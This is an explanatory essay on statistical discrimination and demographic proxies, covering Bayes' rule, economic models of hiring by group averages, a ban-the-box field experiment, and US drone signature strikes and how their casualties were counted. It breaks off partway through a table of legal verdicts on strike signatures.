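# Demographic proxies in AI decisions: when acting on accurate group statistics is wrong

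## What a demographic proxy is and why a rational decision-maker uses one

A demographic proxy is a trait such as race, sex, age or national origin, or a feature that stands in for such a trait, that someone uses to predict a fact about a person they cannot observe directly. Employers cannot see in advance who will do a job well, and banks cannot see who will repay a loan. When such a fact is more common in one group than in another, group membership helps predict it, so a decision-maker who considers membership can expect to make fewer mistakes than one who ignores it. Economists call this statistical discrimination, which means treating people differently by group because membership is informative, not because of dislike for the group. Many countries outlaw much of it, and many people object to it even where it is legal. Their objection is hard to explain because the decision-maker may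 have the facts right.

### Two links under one word

Suppose a firm is hiring for a software help desk and wants people who are quick with the software. The applicant's skill is the *target*, the fact the firm wants to know, but an application form does not show it. The firm does have the ratings that supervisors gave earlier recruits after their first year. The rating is the *label*, the recorded answer that a computer model would learn to predict. The label can be an inaccurate measure of the target. If supervisors are impatient with older staff and rate them below their real skill, a model that predicts the ratings perfectly will predict skill badly.

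Suppose also (the figures are invented) that 60 per cent of applicants under fifty have the skill, compared with 40 per cent of those over fifty. Age predicts the target because these shares, the *base rates* of the two groups, differ. Age is also a *protected trait*, a characteristic whose use law or morality restricts, so the firm deletes the date of birth from its form. But applicants must still enter the year they left school, which reveals their age to within a year or two. The school-leaving year is a *stand-in feature*, a formally neutral feature that predicts a protected trait. Its link to age is separate from the link between age and skill.

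Writers use "proxy" both for a group trait that predicts what the decision-maker wants to know and for a feature that predicts group membership. In the first sense, the economist Edmund Phelps (1972), in *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism*, described an employer who takes skin colour or sex as a "proxy for relevant data not sampled". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* uses the second sense, applying the word to traits that correlate with race or sex, though scholars dispute which correlations should count. A firm that cares only about skill gains something by working out applicants' ages from their school-leaving years only if age has a bearing on skill. If it does, deleting the date of birth achieves little so long as other columns reveal age. Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, thinks the deletion strategy futile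 because a dataset rich enough to be useful will almost inevitably contain stand-ins for every protected trait. Some features, such as a recent software course, are direct evidence of skill and also evidence of youth.

The law mainly distinguishes between using the protected trait and using something neutral. *Direct discrimination* (in US law, disparate treatment) is using the trait itself, as when the help desk rejects every applicant over fifty. *Indirect discrimination* (disparate impact) is applying a neutral rule that burdens one group more, such as requiring a certificate that schools only began to award twenty years ago. An employer who hires half of the men who apply and a tenth of the women has produced a disparate impact, whatever the method. But as Patty and Penn (2022) explain in *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination*, the disparity is typically illegal only if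 the employer relied on something that was not a reasonable measure of job performance. Germany's equal treatment act of 2006 similarly allows a neutral rule with unequal effects if the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Predictive accuracy can therefore excuse indirect discrimination in hiring, but it generally does not excuse rejecting someone because of their sex.

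The two prohibitions can also conflict. New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because no Black candidates would have been promoted and the city feared a disparate impact claim. Twenty firefighters who had passed, nineteen of them white and one Hispanic, sued for disparate treatment, and the Supreme Court ruled for them in 2009. Patty and Penn conclude that reducing one kind of discrimination can make the other worse.

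### Bayes' rule and the two error rates

The base rate still matters after the firm has tested somebody because of Bayes' rule, the rule of probability for revising a belief in light of evidence. The firm starts with how common the property is in the group, then weighs how often the evidence turns up among people who have the property against how often it does among people who lack it.

Suppose the help desk gives every applicant a short test. In both age groups, 80 per cent of people who have the skill pass, as do 20 per cent of those who lack it, so the test is equally accurate for young and old. Of 1,000 applicants under fifty, 600 have the skill and 480 of them pass; 400 lack it and 80 of them pass. A younger applicant who passes therefore has the skill with probability 480 out of 560, or 86 per cent. Of 1,000 applicants over fifty, 400 have the skill and 320 of them pass; 600 lack it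 and 120 of them pass. An older applicant who passes has the skill with probability 320 out of 440, or 73 per cent, so the same test result supports different conclusions about the two applicants.

Whether this changes who gets hired depends on the stakes. According to Patty and Penn, a payoff-maximising employer compares what a good hire earns it with what a bad one costs, and hires applicants whose probability of being good is above the break-even point. If a bad hire costs the help desk three times what a good one earns it, that point is 75 per cent. The firm will then hire every younger applicant who passes the test and reject every older applicant, including the 320 who have the skill and passed.

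A table of the four possible outcomes lets us count the errors. It shows how the older group would fare if the firm hired everyone who passed. "Flagged" means picked out by a rule, whether for a job or a fraud investigation.

| 1,000 applicants over fifty | Pass (flagged) | Fail (not flagged) |
|---|---|---|
| Have the skill (400) | 320 true positives | 80 false negatives |
| Lack the skill (600) | 120 false positives | 480 true negatives |

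The *false positive rate*, calculated from the bottom row, is the share of people without the property whom the rule flags, which is 120 out of 600, or 20 per cent. The *false discovery rate*, calculated from the left-hand column, is the share of flagged people who lack the property, which is 120 out of 440, or 27 per cent. The two are easy to confuse, probably because the numerator is the same 120 people in both. Even the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the false positive rate as a share of everyone whom the algorithm predicts to have the trait, which is actually the false discovery rate.

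The slip matters because the two rates measure different things. People who lack the property need the false positive rate to know how likely the rule is to flag them, while anyone acting on the flag needs the false discovery rate to know how often they will act on the wrong person. One rate can differ between groups even when the other is the same. For the younger applicants the false positive rate is again 20 per cent (80 out of 400), but the false discovery rate is 14 per cent (80 out of 560), about half that of the older group. A pass is therefore a less reliable sign of skill in an older applicant.

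### Phelps's model

Most evidence is a matter of degree, like a graded score. Phelps worked out how an employer should use such a score, and his three-page article is still the usual starting point for economists. His opening example is a traveller in a strange town who makes it a rule never to dine at the hotel. The hotel would sometimes have served the better dinner, but the rule is sensible if finding out takes enough effort and the hotel is worse at least half the time. An employer is in the same position if he believes that one group is less qualified on average and learning about each applicant would cost too much.

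The model has two ingredients. A test score is true ability plus noise, where the noise is everything that makes a score miss the truth, from a bad night's sleep to a lucky guess. And abilities in each group scatter around that group's mean. If ability and noise both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution and are independent of each other, the best estimate of a person's ability is a weighted average. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, put it in its cleanest form:

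estimated ability = (1 − γ) × group mean + γ × test score

γ = variance of ability ÷ (variance of ability + variance of noise)

The weight γ lies between 0 and 1, and test designers call it the test's reliability. If the test is perfect, the noise has no variance, or spread, so γ is 1 and the group mean gets no weight. As the test gets noisier, γ falls and the weight on the group mean rises by the same amount. This is because a score far above the group's average could come from high ability or good luck, and luck is a more likely explanation when the test is noisier.

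Suppose a firm hires anyone whose estimated ability is at least 57. Its applicants come from two groups with mean abilities of 60 and 50, and one applicant from each group scores 60.

| Weight on the score (γ) | Estimate, group mean 60 | Estimate, group mean 50 | Who gets the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 55 | only the first |
| 0.9 | 60 | 59 | both |

With γ at 0.5, the noise varies as much as ability does. The second applicant's estimate is half of 50 plus half of 60, which is 55, and she misses the cut despite having the same score as her rival. With γ at 0.9 she gets in, and the only change between the two rows is that the firm has a better test. The better test also narrows the gap between the scores the two groups need. With γ at 0.5, someone from the first group needs a 54 to clear the cut and someone from the second needs a 64. At 0.9 they need roughly 56.7 and 57.8.

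The estimates are right on average for each group as a whole, and Aigner and Cain based an objection to Phelps on this. If pay follows estimated ability, each group's average pay matches its average ability, and they concluded that the model does not describe economic discrimination at all. In their view, unequal treatment of equal scores is irrelevant because the employer is buying ability, not scores. But their algebra also implies that people of equal *ability* in different groups can receive different estimates. With γ at 0.5, people in the second group whose true ability is 60 will receive estimates that average 55, while equally able people in the first group average 60. The formula pulls each person's estimate towards the mean of their own group, so able members of the lower-scoring group lose and its weaker members gain.

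Groups with the same average ability can also fare differently if a test is noisier for one of them. Aigner and Cain cite evidence that the Scholastic Aptitude Test, the American college entrance exam, predicted college grades less reliably for Black students than for white students. An employer who knows of such a difference will give less weight to scores from the group with the noisier test, which lowers the estimates for its high scorers and raises them for its low scorers. These effects cancel out across the group if pay rises in step with the estimate, but not if the employer hires only people above a cutoff. In an example from Patty and Penn, half of the men and half of the women are qualified, but the test sorts women less well, so a man who passes has a 4/5 probability of being qualified and a woman who passes has a 3/5 probability. An employer who requires a probability of 2/3 hires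 the men who pass and no women. *Statistical discrimination and statistical informativeness* (2022) uses a standard theorem in statistics to show that this kind of discrimination arises precisely from how informative people's observable traits are about their skill, and concludes that it is inevitable.

### Dislike, error and accurate inference

Phelps contrasted his theory with Gary Becker's 1957 model, in which employers dislike hiring Black workers and will give up profit to avoid it. The two kinds of employer can look the same from outside. An applicant over fifty who does not get the help desk job cannot tell whether the manager dislikes working with older people or has done the calculation above. But the two kinds of employer respond differently to better evidence. A more reliable test moved the second applicant's estimate from 55 to 59, and a perfect one would move it to 60. A manager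 who dislikes her group would still prefer the other candidate then, even though both estimates would be 60.

False belief is harder to separate out, because an employer can apply the formula correctly to a wrong group mean and reach the wrong answer. Aigner and Cain doubted that such mistakes could last, since a firm that misjudges a group will overpay some workers, pass over others and lose ground to competitors. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, are less confident that the market will correct these mistakes, because decision-makers often get little feedback. An employer who never hires from a group, for example, never finds out how its members would have done.

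Bohren and colleagues also ran an experiment in which people acting as employers looked at profiles of workers who had answered a set of questions, and stated the highest wage they would pay each one. They offered Americans less than Indians, although the Americans had done slightly better, if anything. An economist who assumed that employers know the true averages would have had to attribute the lower offers to dislike of Americans. But when asked, the employers said they expected the Americans to do much worse, and once they saw the real averages they adjusted their offers in the right direction. The same team reviewed 105 empirical papers on discrimination, published in ten leading economics journals between 1990 and 2018, and found that only 7 had tested for mistaken beliefs. Much of the discrimination which that literature attributes to dislike may therefore come from mistaken beliefs,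 and a decision-maker's assurance that the group statistics are accurate deserves checking.

Even when the statistics are accurate, calling the use of a proxy "rational" means only that it raises the decision-maker's expected accuracy or payoff given the evidence at hand. It doesn't settle whether using the proxy is right. It also takes that evidence as given, although the help desk could have paid for a better test. Onuchic (2022), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, points out that how employers learn about workers is often a choice, in reply to a cynical reader of Phelps who sees no point in fighting "efficient" discrimination. Group averages can also depend on how people expect to be treated, since those who expect rejection have less reason to train. Onuchic adds that the theory gives employers almost no guidance on *which* groups to use. Every applicant belongs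 to many groups, and the formula applies to left-handers or people born in March just as it does to women.

Phelps did not think his account excused discrimination. At the end of the article he wrote, "Discrimination is no less damaging to its victims for being statistical," and he thought it no less important for policy to counter it. But damage alone does not show that someone was wronged, because every rejected applicant suffers some. Hinsch imagines a well-qualified young woman whom employers pass over because women more often leave careers for family reasons, though she has never considered doing so. "Don't judge me by my group!" she tells them. The question is what could be wrong with passing her over if the employer bears women no ill will, has the averages right, gives her own record exactly the weight it deserves, and could not have learned more about her at a reasonable cost.

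## Hiring by group averages

Phelps's formula treats the group averages as fixed, whatever employers do. In 1973 the economist Kenneth Arrow argued that the averages can depend on the employers who act on them. Economists often cite the two men together, but Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, distinguish their explanations of inequality. In Phelps's account the groups differ for some reason outside the model, while in Arrow's they start out identical and come to differ because employers expect them to.

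Arrow imagined firms with unskilled jobs that anyone can do and skilled jobs that require training, which costs some people more than others. A firm can see an applicant's race for free but has to pay to find out whether he has trained. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a trained worker is worth $100 to the firm and that testing an applicant costs $20. If 80 per cent of a group has trained, the firm spends $25 on tests for each trained worker it finds, and competition between firms pushes the wage up to the remaining $75. If only 40 per cent has trained, the firm spends $50 on tests for each trained worker, and the wage is $50. Members of the second group therefore gain less from training, so fewer of them train, and the firms' initial low estimate can turn out to be right.

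Fang and Moro point out a flaw in the model's details. An untrained worker who takes the skilled job gets no pay once the firm has tested him, so he should never accept it. Later economists rebuilt the model around the same idea.

### How identical groups come apart

The best-known version is Coate and Loury's *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (1993). In their model, pay depends only on the job, because paying two groups differently for the same work is flagrantly illegal and easy to detect. Employers discriminate instead when they decide who gets the better job.

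Workers first decide whether to train for the demanding job, each knowing what the training would cost. These costs have the same distribution in both groups. Workers are then matched with employers at random. An employer can see a worker's group and a noisy signal, such as a test score or an impression from an interview, but not whether the worker has trained. Employers gain by giving the demanding job to a trained worker and lose by giving it to an untrained one, so each sets a standard, which is the weakest signal it will accept. By Bayes' rule, the fewer trained people an employer expects to find in a group, the higher the standard it sets for that group's members.

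Workers anticipate that standard. The benefit of training to a worker is the value of the demanding job multiplied by how much training raises the chance of getting it. That increase is small if the standard is so high that hardly anyone gets the job or so low that nearly everyone does. In equilibrium, employers expect a certain share of a group to have trained, and the standard they set in response leads exactly that share to train. Coate and Loury prove that several equilibria exist if workers value the demanding job enough, or if the gain from a good appointment is large enough relative to the loss from a bad one.

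One of their examples uses a test with three results: pass, fail and unclear. Among trained workers, 40 per cent pass and 60 per cent get an unclear result, while among untrained workers, 80 per cent fail and 20 per cent get an unclear result. The demanding job is worth $10,000 to any worker, and workers' training costs are spread evenly between nothing and $10,000. An untrained appointee loses the employer three times what a trained one brings in, so the employer has to be at least 75 per cent sure that a worker is trained before appointing them. Everyone who passes gets the job and, for now, nobody who fails does, so the employer has to decide only about workers with unclear results.

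| | Employers accept an unclear result | Employers insist on a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the job with training | 100% | 40% |
| Chance of the job without training | 20% | 0% |
| Value of training | $8,000 | $4,000 |
| Share of the group that trains | 80% | 40% |
| Chance that someone with an unclear result has trained | 92% | 67% |

Either policy makes sense once workers have responded to it. If employers accept unclear results, enough people train that 92 per cent of unclear results come from trained workers, above the 75 per cent that employers need. If employers insist on a pass, fewer people train and the figure is 67 per cent, which is too low for them to accept unclear results.

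Now suppose the workforce is divided into Greens and Blues, and employers expect 80 per cent of Greens and 40 per cent of Blues to have trained. Both expectations come true. Of 1,000 Greens, 840 get the demanding job. Of 1,000 Blues, 160 get it, and another 240 who paid for training do not. Yet the two groups have the same training costs and take the same test, and if employers had started with the opposite expectations, the Blues would be ahead. Small errors in employers' expectations would not change the pattern. The tipping point in this example is 50 per cent, so employers who thought 45 per cent of Blues had trained would still insist on a pass, and 40 per cent of Blues would still train.

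Fang and Moro call this a coordination failure. A Blue who trains gives employers slightly more reason to trust every other Blue, but nobody pays him for that. Employers lose too. If a trained appointee earns a firm $1,000, then 1,000 Greens bring in $680,000 and 1,000 Blues bring in $160,000. Moving to the better equilibrium would benefit the Blues and the employers and leave the Greens no worse off. "Efficient" is therefore a poor description of this kind of discrimination.

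That harmony of interests depends on the groups not affecting each other at work. Fang and Moro also describe a 2004 model by Moro and Norman in which firms need both skilled and unskilled labour. When more Greens train in that model, Blues gain less by training, and the groups can end up specialising in different jobs. Most models of this type offer no explanation for why one group comes off worse and not the other, beyond the assumption that it is a result of history.

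### Banning the box

If the theory is right, employers who lose information about individuals should rely more on their beliefs about groups. Agan and Starr (2018) tested this in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, using a change in American law. The "box" is the question on a job application that asks whether the applicant has a criminal conviction. By 2016, more than 150 US jurisdictions and 25 states had adopted policies that stop employers from asking it at the start of the hiring process. Most covered only public employers, but New Jersey's and New York City's also covered private firms. Supporters hoped the policies would especially help Black men, who are more likely to have a record.

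Agan and Starr used matched applications, a method economists also call auditing. The researcher sends employers applications from invented people who differ only in the characteristics under study, and counts the replies. Their 2016 draft, *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination*, reports that they sent 15,220 online applications for entry-level jobs at chain restaurants, shops and similar businesses, some before each law took effect in 2015 and some after. They could analyse 14,640 of these. The applicants were all men aged 21 or 22, in pairs of one Black and one white man who applied to the same store at different times. Only their names indicated race. The names came from New Jersey birth records, in which 97 per cent of people with both names on the "Black" list were Black and 92 per cent of those with both names on the "white" list were white.

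They also decided at random whether each applicant had a conviction for a minor, non-violent felony, whether he had a year-long gap between jobs, and whether he had a high school diploma or a GED, the certificate for people who did not finish high school. Then they waited eight weeks for a phone call or an email. Because the assignment was random, differences in how often employers called back could not come from one set of applicants being better qualified than the other.

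J-PAL's *Examining Employer Race-based Discrimination Before and After Ban the Box*, a summary from a research centre that promotes field experiments, gives the final results for the stores that removed the box.

| Callback rate | Black applicants | White applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 10.7% | 11.5% | 0.8 points |
| After the law | 10.4% | 14.8% | 4.4 points |

At stores that removed the box, white applicants got 7 per cent more callbacks than Black applicants before the change, a difference that could have been chance, and 43 per cent more afterwards. Some of this increase might have been seasonal, but the white advantage shrank slightly over the same months at stores that had never had the box, which made up most of the sample. By comparing the two groups of stores, Agan and Starr estimated that the laws widened the gap in callback rates by about four percentage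 points. The estimate is only just statistically significant by the usual test. It also rests on the assumption that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, which Agan and Starr could not check because their data did not go back far enough.

The change occurred because the box had let applicants show that they had no conviction. Employers that asked about convictions called back 13.4 per cent of applicants without one and 8.2 per cent of those with one. Once the box was gone, Black men without convictions could no longer tick "no", and their callbacks fell substantially. White applicants with convictions got more callbacks, apparently because managers now assumed they had none. In Phelps's terms, employers had less informative evidence about each person, so they gave more weight to the group average. They could still check records after an interview in New Jersey or a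 conditional offer in New York, but they had a reason to guess earlier, because interviewing someone they expected to reject would waste time.

Agan and Starr cite other research suggesting that employers also rely more on race when they do not use drug tests or credit checks. They also cite a study by the economists Autor and Scarborough of a retail chain that introduced a personality test on which Black candidates scored lower. The test did not make Black candidates less likely to be hired, and Autor and Scarborough took this as evidence that the chain's managers had already been marking them down.

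The field experiment measured callbacks rather than hires, and the evidence on employment is less consistent. Among early studies using national surveys, one found that fewer Black and Hispanic men were employed after ban-the-box laws, and another found that more Black men were. Those studies examined laws covering public employers, and the surveys did not record who had a conviction. The field experiment also could not test the other half of Coate and Loury's argument, that people who expect a stricter standard train less, because its applicants were fictitious and made no decisions about training.

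### What callbacks leave open

Agan and Starr observed what managers did, but many combinations of beliefs and dislikes can produce the same behaviour, a problem that Bohren and colleagues set out in general form. An employer might offer members of one group $10 less than members of another with identical profiles. He may believe that their work is worth $10 less on average. He may think the groups equally good but want a $10 discount for employing people he dislikes. Or he may believe in a $6 difference and take off another $4 out of dislike. A matched-application study would record the same result in all three cases. Bohren and colleagues call the set of combinations that produce the same level of discrimination an "isodiscrimination curve". An audit can show that an employer discriminates, and roughly how much, but not which combination of belief and dislike is responsible.

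Economists often try to detect dislike by measuring how the two groups really perform. With this method, mistaken beliefs can look like dislike, as the lower offers to Americans in Bohren and colleagues' hiring experiment show. Analysts can also miss dislike that is there. If one group's work is worth $10 less and an employer offers its members $10 less, an analyst who assumes the employer knows the true difference will conclude that dislike plays no part. But the employer may believe the difference is only $2 and deduct the other $8 out of dislike. Analysts can therefore sometimes use performance data to establish that an employer is prejudiced, mistaken or both, but not to determine which.

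In the same experiment, women answered fewer questions correctly than men and employers offered them less, but the gap in offers was much smaller than the gap in performance. When Bohren and colleagues asked the employers about this, they found that the employers had underestimated the performance gap. Without asking, a researcher who made the usual assumption that employers know the facts would have concluded that they were prejudiced against men. The team then showed employers the correct figures. This helps to distinguish error from prejudice, because employers who were merely misinformed should change their offers, while those whose beliefs are a cover for dislike probably will not.

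The ban-the-box study is more informative than an ordinary audit because it compares stores before and after a change in what managers could see. Managers who simply disliked Black applicants could have rejected them while the box was still on the form, but the gap then was under one point. Dislike is therefore a poor explanation for the jump after the box was removed, and beliefs about criminal records are a better one.

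Those beliefs were probably not accurate. J-PAL reports that employers exaggerated the racial difference in conviction rates, and a rough calculation supports this. A conviction lowered an applicant's chance of a callback by 5.2 percentage points. If managers who could not see the record reduced an applicant's chance in proportion to how likely they thought he was to have a conviction, the 3.6-point growth in the racial gap in callbacks implies that they thought Black applicants were about 70 percentage points more likely than white applicants to have one. Agan and Starr cite an estimate that 25 per cent of Black Americans and 6 per cent of other Americans have a conviction. The 70-point figure is only an indication, because that estimate covers the whole population rather than men of 21, and a strict cutoff could turn a modest difference in belief into a large one in callbacks.

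The GED results also count against the idea that managers used the evidence as well as they could. According to J-PAL, having a GED instead of a diploma predicts a criminal record much more strongly than race does. About one GED in seven is earned in prison. Yet having a GED had no clear effect on callbacks, whether or not the application asked about criminal records. The managers had a better proxy on the same form and seem to have ignored it in favour of race, which illustrates Onuchic's complaint that the theory does not specify which groups employers should use.

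### Correct beliefs that help to keep a gap open

Better information can correct a manager who overestimates how many Black applicants have convictions. It would not change the beliefs of the employers of the Greens and Blues, whose figures are already right, including their belief that 40 per cent of Blues have trained. Coate and Loury accept that these employers act rationally, but add that group identity "conveys information only because employers expect it to". Employers who conclude that Blues are naturally less capable are wrong about the cause, a mistake that Coate and Loury suspect is common in real stereotyping. But the equilibrium does not depend on this mistake, and would survive even if every employer understood how it worked.

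"Rational" here describes a decision made after the workers have either trained or not. Given the Blues now applying, the employer earns more by requiring a pass than by accepting an unclear result. But when the next Blues decide whether to train, that policy will give most of them a good reason not to. The employer's belief is accurate, and it will stay accurate partly because the employer acts on it.

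Patty and Penn conclude from models of this kind that a rule's errors affect whether people acquire skill in the first place. Researchers who study algorithmic fairness usually treat a person's skill as fixed before anyone applies the rule, and then count the rule's errors. Training raises a Green's chance of the demanding job by 80 percentage points and a Blue's by only 40, because employers overlook three in five of the Blues who have trained. A designer who measured Blues' skill once and treated it as fixed would build the effect of the old rule into the new one.

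An employer who accepts all this could still reply that he can't change it, and Coate and Loury agree that he can't do so alone. Workers train before they know which employer they will meet, so they respond to the standard that employers apply in general. If one firm in 200 starts accepting unclear results from Blues, the value of training to a Blue rises from $4,000 to $4,020, and the share of Blues who train rises from 40 per cent to 40.2 per cent. For every 1,000 Blues it sees, the firm hires about 240 more trained workers and 120 more untrained ones. It loses three times as much on each untrained worker as it earns on each trained one, so its profit on Blues falls by about three-quarters.

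This is a good answer to the objection that he could close the gap by himself. It is a weaker answer to the trained Blues with unclear results, because he could have given them the job, even at a loss. Not every employer can use it, either. Where a firm promotes its own staff, much of the relevant learning happens after people join, in response to that firm's own standards. Coate and Loury observe that an employer in this position who understood the mechanism would try different standards to test whether his belief about a group was true.

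In other cases, employers would have to act together or the government would have to step in. Holding Greens and Blues to a single standard would give them the same reason to train. But to enforce it, a regulator would need to see everything the employer saw, which outsiders rarely can. Coate and Loury give the example of judging whether a university applied one standard in two separate tenure decisions. They therefore study a cruder form of affirmative action, which requires employers to give the demanding job to the same share of each group.

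In some cases the requirement is certain to work. If the test reveals little about who has trained, or if training is a poor investment for the average worker even at the best of times, employers will end up with the same belief about both groups, and the government can then lift the requirement without anyone changing their behaviour. But in the example above it makes matters worse. Suppose that Blues are a tenth of the workforce. Employers now have to appoint 84 per cent of them, as they do with Greens, and because there are few Blues, the cheapest way to comply is to appoint many who fail the test. A Blue who can expect the job after failing has less reason to train. The share of Blues who train falls from 40 per cent to 20, and employers end up appointing three-quarters of the Blues who fail. Their opinion of the group is then lower than before and still correct. Coate and Loury think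 that rewarding workers directly for advancing would be more reliable than making employers promote them, since it would not lead employers to lower the standard.

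## Signature strikes: killing people whose identities are unknown

In 2008 the United States began using armed drones in Pakistan to kill people who fit a pattern, without knowing their identities. Being male and of fighting age counted against people there, somewhat as race counted against applicants in the callback experiment. An employer who relies on a group average can check his guess later by looking up a criminal record or seeing how the recruit performs, but commanders who order these strikes may never learn whom they killed.

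A *personality strike* is an attack on a particular person whom officials have identified in advance. One example is the 2011 drone strike in Yemen that killed the American-born Anwar al-Awlaki. A *signature strike* is an attack on people whose identities are unknown, but whose behaviour or characteristics match a pattern linked to militants. According to *A Dangerous Custom* (Byrne, 2018), the evidence for a personality strike is intelligence about a specific individual, while the evidence for a signature strike is a combination of circumstances.

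### From named leaders to unnamed men

In early 2008 the Bush administration stopped requiring drone operators in Pakistan to confirm that they had found a particular militant leader. According to *Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes* (Zenko, 2012), operators could now hit a convoy that resembled those of al-Qaeda or Taliban leaders on the run if they judged the risk to civilians low. That summer President Bush relaxed the standard further. "If it seemed reasonable, you could hit it," one of his officials said. President Obama objected when a CIA official told him that the agency could see many military-age men linked to terrorist activity but did not always know who they were. He still let the practice continue in Pakistan, and in April 2012 he extended it to Yemen.

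Zenko thinks the practice is older, and counts the CIA's killing of Abu Ali al-Harithi in Yemen in November 2002 as a signature strike. That seems a stretch, because an analyst had recognised al-Harithi's voice on a satellite phone before the drone fired. But the decision to fire also rested partly on a guess about the people with him, based on their sex. His group set out in two cars, with the women in one and the men in the other, and an official said afterwards that the Americans would not have fired otherwise. The missile killed five other men in al-Harithi's car, including an American citizen the CIA had not known was there.

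In May 2013 Obama announced stricter rules that allowed strikes only against terrorists who posed a continuing and imminent threat to Americans, and only with "near certainty" that no civilian would be killed or hurt. The rules did not apply to the CIA's strikes in Pakistan, where it could still target unknown people who posed no imminent threat. In *Obama's Drone Strikes Reforms Don't Apply to 46 Percent* (2015), Zenko calculated that 44 of the 96 drone strikes since the announcement had been in Pakistan.

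Nobody outside the government has a full list of the signatures. In a 2013 lecture, the law professor Kevin Jon Heller put the number at about 14 or more (summarised by UCLA International Institute, 2013). Some signatures describe conduct, such as transporting weapons, but others describe little more than a person's demographic group and where he lives, such as being a man of military age in an area of known terrorist activity.

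Heller believes that most American drone attacks were signature strikes, and cites two figures in *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes*, a post on the law blog Opinio Juris. Reuters reported in 2010 that only 8 per cent of the 500 "militants" drones had killed since 2008 were of high enough rank, middle or senior, for anyone to have known their identities beforehand. In 2011 an American official said that signature strikes had killed twice as many "wanted terrorists" as personality strikes had.

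Neither figure measures the share of strikes. A missile aimed at a group may kill ten people and one aimed at a leader may kill two, so signature strikes could account for most deaths without being most of the strikes. The 8 per cent is also based on rank, and an intelligence agency may know a foot soldier's name. Both figures depend on the government's judgement of who was a militant. The University of Cincinnati's *Secret War* reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British news organisation, counted at least 430 strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2018, with 2,515 to 4,026 deaths. Those totals do not separate signature strikes from the rest. The figures support the claim that signature strikes were common, but not any precise share.

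### What sex, age and behaviour can establish

Officials told the New York Times in 2012 that it was simple logic to think people in an area of known terrorist activity were probably up to no good. Bayes' rule offers a way to test this claim. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a district has 80,000 inhabitants and 400 of them are fighters, all among its 20,000 men of military age. A randomly chosen inhabitant has a 0.5 per cent chance of being a fighter, and a randomly chosen man of military age has a 2 per cent chance. Knowing someone's sex and age can therefore quadruple the probability, but an operator who treated every man of military age as a fighter would still be wrong 98 times in 100.

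In this example, 60 per cent of fighters but only 3 per cent of the other men also show a behavioural signature, such as travelling at night in an armed group.

| 20,000 men of military age | Show the signature | Do not show it |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters (400) | 240 | 160 |
| Other men (19,600) | 588 | 19,012 |

A man who shows the signature has a 240 in 828, or 29 per cent, chance of being a fighter. The signature is a reasonably good indicator, since it is twenty times as common among fighters as among other men and its false positive rate is only 3 per cent. But its false discovery rate is 71 per cent, because other men outnumber fighters 49 to 1. If commanders struck everyone who showed it, they would kill about five other men for every two fighters.

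Without the demographic proxy, the probability would fall from 29 per cent to 9. This assumes that an analyst could see the behaviour but not who was behaving that way, and that 3 per cent of women, children and old men showed it too. A second signature as good as the first would raise the probability from 29 per cent to 89, provided the two were independent, meaning that an innocent man who shows one is no more likely than any other innocent man to show the other. Location also matters. The first signature alone would give 95 per cent at a camp where half the men are fighters, so the same behaviour can justify much more confidence at a training camp than on a public road.

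### The military-age-male rule

In 2012 the New York Times reported on how the Obama administration recorded deaths from drone strikes. According to several officials, it "in effect counts all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants", unless explicit intelligence proves a man innocent after his death. Military doctrine does not define "military-age male", but *'Military Age Males' in US Drone Strikes*, from the research charity Action on Armed Violence (AOAV), takes it to mean every male over 16.

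In the terms of the help desk example, the target is whether a man was a fighter and the label is how he is recorded. Operators use two proxies, sex and age, to help predict who is a fighter. Under the reported rule, officials then use the same proxies to label the men killed, and so to decide whether the prediction was right. Suppose strikes kill 1,000 men of military age, and intelligence later clears one in fifty of those who were not fighters.

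| Fighters among the 1,000 dead | Other men | Cleared afterwards | Recorded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 100 | 2 | 99.8% |
| 500 | 500 | 10 | 99.0% |
| 100 | 900 | 18 | 98.2% |

When the true share of fighters falls from 90 per cent to 10, the record barely changes. One in fifty may be too high, since it is hard to prove a man innocent when nobody knows his name.

In Coate and Loury's model, employers' low expectations of the Blues come true, whereas counting a dead farmer as a combatant only makes the records wrong. The damage comes when somebody relies on those records. An analyst who took the base rate of combatants from past strikes would start the next calculation at nearly 100 per cent when the real figure might be 2 per cent, and a model trained on the same records would learn the same mistake. One former official complained to the New York Times that his colleagues "count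 the corpses" without really being sure who they are.

In July 2016 the government published its own casualty figures and denied that it counted all military-age males killed in strikes as combatants (The Verge, 2016). The denial may be compatible with the newspaper's account, because the officials had described what the practice amounted to "in effect", not a written policy. Outsiders can't tell whether the government counted this way, because its report gave one total for seven years of strikes. AOAV compares the government's figures for 2009 to 2015, which cover Pakistan, Yemen, Somalia and Libya, with the Bureau's. The last row is calculated from the other two.

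| | US government | Bureau of Investigative Journalism |
|---|---|---|
| All deaths | 2,436 | 2,753 |
| Civilian deaths | 64–116 | 380–801 |
| Civilian share | 3–5% | 14–29% |

The two counts of the dead differ by only 13 per cent, but the Bureau's count of civilians is six or seven times the government's, so the dispute is mostly about who the dead were. AOAV attributes the gap to the government's treatment of young men. The government said that outside groups rely on press reports and propaganda, and that it may have reliable information about combatants whom others take for civilians. Either explanation could produce these totals. The Bureau's list of named victims in Pakistan doesn't settle the question. Of the 610 adults whose sex it gives, 607 were men, but strikes that hit only fighters would also kill mostly men.

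### Heller's sorting of the signatures

A government that kills someone abroad must justify both entering the other country's territory and killing the person. Heller argues that American officials tend to conflate the two. The right of self-defence may justify entering the territory, but the killing must still be lawful under either humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, or human rights law, which applies outside it.

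For strikes within an armed conflict, he asks whether fitting the signature makes a man a lawful target, and whether there is enough evidence that this particular man fits it. A strike is lawful only if both answers are yes.

| Signature | Heller's verdict | Reason or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Transporting weapons | Lawful | Merely being armed is not enough |
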